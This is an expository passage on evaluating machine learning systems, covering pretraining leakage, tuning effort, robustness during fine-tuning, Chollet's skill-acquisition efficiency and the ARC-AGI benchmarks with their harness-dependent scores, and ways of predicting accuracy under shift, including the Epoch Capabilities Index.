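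Whether a task is new to a model depends on what the model has already seen. VTAB forbids pretraining on the images of its test tasks, even without their labels, but a model can still learn closely related things from other images. For example, ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and one of VTAB's tasks is to classify pets. With extensive tuning, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 90.4% on that task, compared with 48.0% for a network trained from scratch. On judging the height of a camera from pictures of toys, the pretrained network scored only 57.8%, compared with 79.1% for the network trained from scratch. Much of the apparent general ability to learn new visual tasks is familiarity with tasks like ImageNet.

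In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of leakage in tests that train a network on some image styles and test it on another. These tests usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues compared linear probing, which relies heavily on the pretrained weights, with fine-tuning, which makes more use of the training styles. If performance on the unseen style came mostly from the training styles, fine-tuning should score higher.

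| Pretraining and test | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels, tested on photographs (PACS) | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| ImageNet with labels, tested on sketches (PACS) | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet with labels, average of four styles (OfficeHome) | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet without labels, average of four styles (OfficeHome) | 43.4% | 57.3% |

Fine-tuning clearly outperformed linear probing on sketches, which look least like ImageNet, but had no advantage on photographs. In most cases, the closer a test style was to ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the pretrained weights supply much of the accuracy on styles close to ImageNet, and that a training method could rise in the rankings by preserving those weights rather than by learning from the training styles.

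The last row is weaker evidence. Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining without labels leaks less, and recommend it for these tests. But Zhai and colleagues had found that networks pretrained this way can contain useful information that a simple classifier cannot extract. In that case, linear probing would do badly even if the leakage were the same.

When a commercial model's training data is private, nobody can check whether it followed a ban on pretraining with the test tasks. Newly written test material helps, and so does a zero-shot run like the one for CL-bench. A zero-shot score near chance shows that the model could not already do the task, but it may still have been trained on something similar and therefore needed fewer examples.

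### Answer format, tuning effort and luck

Examples also show a model what an answer should look like. Model B might have scored 20% because it could not do the task, or because it wrote "the second one" when the scoring software accepted only the letter B. Dou and colleagues write that examples in a prompt mainly teach the format of a task and simple rules of thumb, but they do not test this claim.

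A tester can check how much of the gain comes from the format by adding a third condition, in which the ten examples have the right format but randomly chosen labels. If B scored 50% in that condition, 30 points of its 48-point gain would probably come from the format and 18 from the content of the examples. However, random labels may mislead a model, which would make the content look more important than it is. The tester can avoid this problem by stating the format in the instructions and comparing scores with and without examples, but instructions may not convey the format as well as examples do.

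Differences in tuning can be as large as differences between models. In VTAB's light setting, which tries four combinations of training settings per task, pretraining on ImageNet raised the average from 42.1% to 65.6%, a gain of 23.5 points. With a much broader search, the averages were 59.2% without pretraining and 71.2% with it, a gain of 12 points. Using the broader search only for the pretrained network would have given a gain of 29.1 points, and using it only for the other network would have given 6.4.

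Between the acceptance and publication of Triantafillou and colleagues' paper, a colleague suggested a higher learning rate for MAML, one of the methods they tested. That change alone improved MAML's scores significantly.

Tuning also uses labelled examples. If someone gives a model ten examples but chooses the prompt's wording by its accuracy on 500 other labelled items, the result is not a ten-shot score. VTAB's 1,000 examples include any that the researcher uses to choose settings.

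With few examples, the score also depends on which examples are drawn. If accuracy varies between draws with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single draw can be 20 points off, while the average of 600 draws has a margin of error of 0.8 points. Giving every model the same draws makes comparisons more precise. VTAB repeats each final run with three random seeds but the same 1,000 examples, so its repeats don't measure how much the score depends on the choice of examples.

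More draws do not reduce the effect of which tasks are chosen. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) tested 32 models on VTAB and argues that the winner can depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. For example, in the scores that Zhai and colleagues published, a network also pretrained to recognise how far a picture has been rotated averaged 71.5% after the broad search, against 71.2% for the one without this extra training. It was ahead on only 9 of the 19 tasks, including a 17.4-point lead on counting objects. Without the counting task, it would have been behind by 0.7 points on average.

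### Robustness during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a new task also changes its robustness to shifts in that task. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned pretrained image networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and measured their effective robustness after each pass through the training data. Effective robustness is the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

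As pretrained networks were fine-tuned on ImageNet, their effective robustness rose, peaked and then fell. Effective robustness is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a network's ImageNet accuracy predicts. By the end of training it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and the renditions in ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights never showed much. Larger and more varied pretraining data gave a higher peak. At its peak, the best network also correctly classified about 10% of the ImageNet pictures that every standard model got wrong, and Andreassen and colleagues found no pattern in which pictures these were.

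Accuracy under shift kept rising while effective robustness fell, so the decline is not a reason to stop training early. The paper's fit for ImageNetV2 predicts that a standard model with 70% ordinary accuracy will score 57.2% under shift, and one with 80% will score 68.8%. A network that was 3 points above the fit at 70% ordinary accuracy and exactly on it at 80% would lose all its effective robustness, but its accuracy under shift would still rise from 60.2% to 68.8%.

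Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve the network's effective robustness to the end of fine-tuning, but failed. When they mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data, the network kept 63% accuracy on its old task instead of 39%, but no more of its effective robustness. Keeping the old class labels and changing the order of easy and hard examples did not work either.

Later in 2021, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues reported more success in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They averaged CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The resulting model was more accurate on shifted test sets than the fine-tuned model, and no less accurate on ImageNet.

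In other later work, Shi and colleagues found that effective robustness depends on the choice of ordinary test set. This may apply here, because a network early in fine-tuning still gets most of its ability from data other than ImageNet. Part of the peak could then come from judging the network by ImageNet accuracy alone.

The measure also needs a line relating accuracy under shift to ordinary accuracy, and many tasks don't have one. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, 2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on full datasets, 100 examples per class or 10 examples per class. They tested the networks on 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted datasets, and accuracy under shift closely followed ordinary accuracy on only some of the pairs. They never saw accuracy under shift fall as ordinary accuracy rose, so they advise maximising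 ordinary accuracy. Teney and colleagues later did see this happen on several datasets, including the tumour slides, so that advice is unsafe for a new task unless someone has also measured accuracy under the shift.

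## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

A model can get a high few-shot score because it learns quickly from examples, or because its developers had already trained it on something close to the new task. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that every test of skill has this weakness, since developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or giving the system unlimited practice.

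Chollet uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, which is evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is not such evidence, because its programmers may have supplied it. Chollet concludes that a measure of generality must account for what a system knew at the start and how much practice it had. He calls this skill-acquisition efficiency and proposes it as a definition of intelligence.

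### Chollet's definition

In simplified form, the definition is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Chollet measures the last three terms against the solution, meaning the shortest program that does the task well enough. He uses algorithmic complexity, H, where H(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and H(x | y) is that length when the program can use y.

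- Priors are the share of the solution that the system holds before it practises: [H(solution) − H(solution | initial system)] ÷ H(solution). Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in practice, added up over all the steps and divided by H(solution). "New" means new to this system, so a slow learner that needs the same lesson ten times accumulates more experience than one that needs it once.
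- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one combines the initial system with the shortest program that would have been perfect in practice: H(solution | practice program, initial system) ÷ H(solution).
- Skill is the level that the evaluator regards as sufficient, and value is a weight for how much the evaluator cares about the task.

The full formula also averages over the possible courses of practice. It counts only those that bring the system to the required skill level, so a system that learns a task only half the time gets a lower score.

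Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. A system is given two points, −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if above zero", but this rule mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly.

Suppose the solution to a game is 1,000 bits long, and two systems learn to play it well enough. If the shortest practice program contains all the relevant information that practice supplied, the three shares add up to 1.

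| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 100 bits (0.1) | 700 bits (0.7) |
| Experience | 300 bits (0.3) | 200 bits (0.2) |
| Generalisation difficulty | 600 bits (0.6) | 100 bits (0.1) |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 1.5 | 0.11 |

A test of skill would rate the two systems equal, while Chollet's formula gives A more than thirteen times B's score.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly. Mathematicians have proved that no program can compute H for every input. A compression program gives an upper limit, but no general method can rule out a shorter program. Averaging over every task and every course of practice is also infeasible, and researchers have to choose how much each task is worth and what level of skill is sufficient. Chollet presents the formula as a guide for research and test design, and considers it impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full. He recommends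 comparing only systems with similar priors, at the same level of skill, and counting how much experience each one needed.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter condensed some 70 earlier definitions of intelligence into a competing one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition doesn't adjust for built-in knowledge, so it gives no reason to rank A above B on this game. Someone who only needs the game played would also have no reason to prefer A.

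Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting how a system will handle a task that nobody prepared it for. A's record suggests that it would learn another unfamiliar game, whereas B may be good only at this one. The prediction is less clear for a system that has extensive knowledge of nearly everything. That knowledge may well help with most new tasks, but each relevant piece lowers the system's score. Chollet accepts that other definitions may be valid in other contexts.

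### Hidden puzzles and shared basic knowledge

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and gets three tries to draw the exact result for a new grid.

The design tries to hold priors equal instead of measuring them. The puzzles use only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after: objects persist, some things pursue goals, small numbers can be compared, and shapes have insides and symmetries. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. Every solver sees the same few examples of each rule, which limits experience. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private to stop developers from coding the answers themselves.

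Chollet did not measure ARC's generalisation difficulty, which he listed as a weakness. He also had no evidence yet that ARC scores predict success at anything else, and he warned that its thousand puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts.

To show that a puzzle is fair, the designers check that people can solve it. The phrase "humans score 100%" means that somebody could solve each puzzle, and the typical person does worse. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that two people who tested the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and solved all of them between them. It also reports an independent study in which 1,729 crowd workers averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

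AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power, according to Chollet's announcement, reproduced in Willison (2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

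The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. More than 400 untrained people helped calibrate it. The best entry in that year's competition, from a team at NVIDIA, scored 24%.

The foundation now believes that developers trained models heavily on this kind of puzzle, deliberately or not. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a model could write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on its successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle is likely to resemble something from training, so the model needs to adapt much less. Chollet had recommended in 2019 that a benchmark avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will.

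The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. The model had clearly been exposed to ARC data before, but this doesn't show how much of its score came from that exposure.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. An agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo an action or click any cell. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to learn what the objects do and what counts as winning, and then apply this in later, harder levels.

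There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for competitions. The public games are easier, and the designers deliberately made the others different from them. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. Like Chollet's H, this test measures how much of one solution is already contained in another, but it can be used in practice.

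Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on a first attempt. The designers revised games that did not qualify. This rule ensures that people can solve every game, but it gives little indication of how often a randomly chosen person would finish one. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI.

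### The action-efficiency score

The score, relative human action efficiency or RHAE, compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline. The baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle values if their number is even. If the agent takes a actions, the technical report gives the score for a completed level as:

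level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

An uncompleted level scores zero. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 25, the ratio is 0.8 and the score is 64%. An agent that takes 40 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Thinking, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count as actions.

The printed formula allows a level score of up to 1.15², or 132%, but the report's text gives 115% as the maximum. The difference affects only agents faster than the baseline.

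Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the score for a game is the smaller of two numbers:

cap = weights of the completed levels ÷ weights of all levels

average = sum of (weight × level score) ÷ weights of all levels

The total is the mean over all games. The table gives a worked example for an invented game with five levels. The report's own examples also use five, though its design rules require at least six.

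| Level (weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.42, so the agent scores 4.42 ÷ 15, or 29.5%, even though it completes four of five levels and never takes more than twice as long as a person. The cap of 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%, has no effect here.

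People lose points in the same way. OpenAI estimated from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48%. A model that scores 50% is therefore about as good as the average tester, but a reader who has seen the slogan "humans score 100%" would think the model is only half as good as a person.

The designers squared the ratio to discourage trial and error. In a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games, the winner scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions change the picture and used this to guide its search. Such a method can finish levels without much understanding, but it uses many actions.

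To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human median on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn at most about 4%. But the levels come in order, so an agent stopped on level 3 also loses levels 4 and 5, which carry 60% of the weight in a five-level game. The rule would most reduce the score of an agent that explored at length and then played well.

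*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. Actions are a reasonable stand-in for experience in Chollet's formula, because an agent that needs fewer of them has usually seen less of the game. But the count also includes the moves that carry out a plan. An agent that understood a game at once but took a roundabout route could get the same score as one that learned slowly and then played perfectly.

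*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) objects more broadly that similar efficiency doesn't establish that a person and a model learned the same concepts or revised the same hypotheses, and that there is no reason to treat human-like efficiency as the standard of good reasoning. This objection limits what a high score means, but it doesn't affect the comparison of how many actions the person and the model needed.

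### How the harness changed the scores

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and 13.3% on the public ones. The low scores puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes in the harness, which the researchers found by reading the model's attempts.

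The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, which replaces an overlong history with a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

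Both settings were already standard in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so nobody had designed them for these games. The tripled score is for the public games only. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But it also describes Opus 5's score as four times the previous record, which fits the 7.8% on the semi-private games. The 38.3% and 30.2% therefore probably come from different sets, and the public games are easier.

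A more elaborate harness raised the same model's score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games, and two Claude models together reached 99%. The scoring method raised these results somewhat, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score.

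The foundation leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. To show that these scores can mean little, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying recorded human moves. It also had outside researchers build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

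The September results for GPT-6 Astra came from the semi-private games, so replaying public solutions cannot explain them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two setups. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and uses compaction. Three months later, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the same comparison for two newer models.

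| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

At high effort, GPT-6 Astra's scores with the Standard harness and the adapter differ by 45 points. The usual comparison is between its best results, 62.7% and 99.9%, which used different levels of effort. More effort helped a lot with the Standard harness but barely helped with the adapter, perhaps because extra thought on each turn partly replaces the reasoning that the model lost from earlier turns. The Standard runs also cost more ($26,098 at maximum effort, compared with $17,332) because the model took more actions.

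Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the Standard harness, at 81.2%, but a different model reached 100% with the adapter.

Harnesses affected scores before ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles in late 2025, a system from the company Poetiq that coordinated existing models scored 54%, while Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45%. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Poetiq's system cost $30.57 per puzzle, less than half as much as Gemini.

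### Whether the score belongs to the model

The foundation chose a plain harness to compare models on equal terms and to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of people who wrote software for one benchmark. It also pointed out that human testers solve the games without a briefing or tools.

But those testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning makes the comparison with people less fair, and it tests the model in a condition it was not trained for and its users rarely encounter. OpenAI is right that this condition partly explains the low July scores. The jump from 54.8% to 99.9% for one model at one level of effort is strong evidence of this, because the foundation ran both tests itself on the same hidden games.

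Chollet largely conceded the point. According to The Decoder, he regards general-purpose settings as fair if their makers did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He accepts that companies will then use different settings, provided that they report the settings and the cost. However, the tester and other outsiders cannot check what the preserved reasoning contains, and a difference between two companies' scores may come from their memory systems.

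Neither setup isolates the model. Someone choosing a product needs the score measured with that product's settings, while a researcher comparing models that can remember only through their own notes needs the Standard score. Both need to know the harness and reasoning effort behind any published score.

### Whether preparation counts as experience

In Chollet's formula, priors cover everything in the system when the test begins, so training on thousands of imitation puzzles fairly clearly counts, as does a strategy that an engineer wrote into the harness. Both put part of the solution into the system beforehand. Retained reasoning and compaction would hardly count, because they contain almost no information about any particular game. This supports Chollet's distinction between general settings and harnesses built for the benchmark.

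The ARC-AGI-3 score counts an agent's actions in the game and makes no deduction for earlier practice. An agent that practised on a million similar games gets the same credit as one that never saw the format, if both take the same number of actions. The foundation can only try to discourage such preparation by hiding games and by testing general-purpose models without special software.

Entrants are expected to prepare for the foundation's competitions. They know the format months in advance, and they must run their systems offline on limited hardware. On December 4, 2026, the foundation released the year's results. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner, and four teams passed the 85% target, according to Faisal. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives Chen's score. Tufa Labs won the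 separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses an open model with 176 billion parameters and scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two competitions' public leaderboards. In each game, the agent tests ideas about the rules with short bursts of actions and records in files what it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but one of the selected entries in each competition used weights from reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the high scores to many complementary design and training choices.

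Such a system learns each hidden game during the test, so its score reflects more than memory. Part of the score also comes from what its developer learned about the benchmark. The results don't show how large that part is, but running the same system on a new kind of task, before its developer can change it, would give a rough idea.

Human players also have relevant experience before they start. Most adults have used screens and keys for years, and many have played video games. One of the public games gives the player three lives, a convention people have to learn. The designers avoided numbers, letters and familiar symbols, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it. A comparison of human and AI learning that counted all of a model's training would also have to count some of what people had learned before playing.

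### What a solved test of novelty still shows

In March 2026, the foundation described ARC-AGI-3 as the only unsaturated benchmark of general agentic intelligence it knew of. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% less than six months later and used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of the levels. This shows that an AI system can learn unfamiliar games of this kind as efficiently as people do, at least when efficiency is measured in actions.

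The model wasn't necessarily as efficient in other respects. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered the 55 games once. The foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, which comes to roughly $20 per game. Chollet had noted that a definition might also include efficiency in computation, time and energy. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost beside the score for this reason.

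With the Provider Adapter, the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. The cap on each game also hides how far a model exceeds the human baseline, since a model that matches the baseline on every level already scores 100%. Low scores are still informative, because a model that fails these games with its normal settings lacks something that other models have.

Limiting a system's resources can make an old test difficult again. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch using only the puzzles. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that, excluding language models and systems that use masses of artificial puzzles, ARC is still far from solved as a test of learning from little data. This version of the test fits Chollet's definition better than the leaderboard does, because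 it limits the system's prior knowledge.

The program that Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network. It searches for short rules using hand-written core knowledge, and it scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. This program and a high-scoring language model differ in their priors, their experience and the amount of computation they use, so ranking them by score alone would leave out most of what makes the comparison interesting.

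Researchers don't yet know whether success at ARC predicts success elsewhere. Chollet suggested in 2019 that a system with human-level scores could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative. The foundation points out that progress on its first two benchmarks coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and useful coding agents. That is some evidence for the prediction, but scores on many other benchmarks rose in the same period. Now that several systems solve the puzzles, researchers can test the prediction by comparing ARC scores with performance on unrelated new tasks.

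The foundation thinks the gap between human and artificial intelligence keeps changing, so measuring it requires new tests. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The earliest scores, from models finished before the release, will be the best evidence of how those models handle something new, because their developers will not have prepared for the test's format.

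## Whether one measure can stand in for the rest

Testing a system on shifted data, under attack, over repeated runs and on unfamiliar tasks takes time and money, and few developers do all four. If the scores rose and fell together, developers could measure one inexpensive score instead of the rest. Researchers have checked this for image classifiers by examining which other scores predict accuracy on shifted test sets.

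### Predicting accuracy under shift from other scores

In their 2022 study of more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks, Wenzel and colleagues measured each network's ordinary error, calibration, error under adversarial attack and error on pictures with 17 kinds of artificial corruption. For each of 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted datasets, they ranked the networks by each measure and calculated the rank correlation with the ranking by error on the shifted dataset. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

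Error under shift had an average correlation of 0.49 with ordinary error and 0.44 with error on corrupted pictures. Corruption tests mostly repeat the information from ordinary tests, since the two errors had a correlation of 0.68 with each other. When Wenzel and colleagues adjusted for ordinary error, much as effective robustness does, the correlation for corrupted pictures fell from 0.44 to 0.01. Error under attack also added almost no information. Calibration on ordinary data did not predict accuracy or even calibration under shift.

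Ordinary error was the best predictor of error under shift among measures that need only ordinary data, but its average correlation of 0.49 is too low for it to replace a shifted test. The relationship also varied by task, with accuracy under shift following ordinary accuracy closely for pictures of everyday objects and hardly at all for camera-trap photographs. The average would be the same if half the tasks had a correlation of 0.98 and the other half had none, so a developer cannot use the average to judge how well ordinary error will work as a predictor on a new task. Error on a second shifted dataset for the same task was a better predictor than anything measured on ordinary data.

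*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary accuracy with seven other measures, most of which describe how abruptly a network's answers change as a picture changes. One experiment used small networks with 50% to 95% of their weights removed by one of three methods. On brightened pictures, ordinary accuracy explained 89% to 97% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the method. On pixelated pictures, the best predictor was different for each method. On pictures with random noise, ordinary accuracy explained at most 47% of the variation, and for the method that gave this figure, networks with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse. The paper concluded that no known measure is consistently the best. This is compatible with the larger study, because the best predictor on average can still fail on a particular shift.

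### Predicting accuracy without labels

Measuring accuracy on a second shifted dataset requires correct labels, and a hospital may have thousands of new scans without diagnoses. Several methods therefore estimate accuracy on unlabelled data from a model's outputs. One sets a threshold on the model's confidence. If the model gets 90% of its labelled validation pictures right, the method picks the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 90% of them, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 60% of the new pictures, the method predicts 60% accuracy. Another method estimates accuracy from how often different models agree.

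*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true performance for the two methods above, and the number of methods that exceeded a correlation of 0.7.

| Shifted test set | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pictures (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
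| New backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set (ImageNetV2) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Camera traps (Terra Incognita) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 of 10 |
| Worst group in Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| Worst group of chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

The methods did worst on groups where a shortcut misleads the model. In a set of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, and models tend to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. A method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy therefore overestimates accuracy on blond men. For this group, one method's estimates had a correlation of −0.92 with measured accuracy. The group has only 180 test pictures, so the measurements are noisy, but noise would pull the correlation towards zero and cannot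 explain a strong negative value. Yu and colleagues also tried five methods on another dataset divided by class, which creates small groups without a strong misleading shortcut, and the methods worked reasonably well.

Even a perfect rank correlation does not show how accurate the models are. A method that predicts accuracies of 95%, 90% and 85% for models whose true accuracies are 70%, 60% and 50% ranks them perfectly. It would help a hospital choose among the models but not decide whether any is good enough. By labelling 400 randomly chosen scans, the hospital could estimate each model's accuracy directly, with a margin of error of at most 5 points.

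### Extracting a common factor

Generality raises a similar question, because a model may have scores on dozens of benchmarks. Principal component analysis is a standard way to look for a common factor behind them:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component.
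4. Repeat the search for sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and stop when a new component explains little.

If four benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.6, the first principal component explains (1 + 3 × 0.6) ÷ 4, or 70%, of the variation, and the other three explain 10% each. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, each component explains 25%, so no single number can summarise them.

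Wenzel and colleagues applied factor analysis, a related method, to 16 measures of their image networks and kept four factors. The first covered errors on ordinary, corrupted and attacked pictures. The second appeared only in measures taken on shifted data. Calibration had its own factor, and so did a measure of how much predictions differ between groups of pictures.

Language-model benchmarks have more in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first resembled general capability. The second distinguished models that are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models.

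### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The table in the first step usually has many gaps, because no model has taken every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed into the Epoch Capabilities Index, fits this formula to the scores that exist:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

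The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have slope 1. One model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is about 2. Another scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 3. The second model ranks higher despite its lower score, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy benchmark. The difficulties are estimated from models tested on several of the benchmarks.

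The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

The single capability measure is informative. It explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, though it had been fitted to those same scores. A fairer check is how well it predicts the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability measure explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while 18 individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%.

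But a single index hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, which performs on mathematics like a model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere.

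The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions stayed the same. Because the inputs are average scores, two models can have the same index even if one fails a particular group of users or gives different answers on repeated runs.

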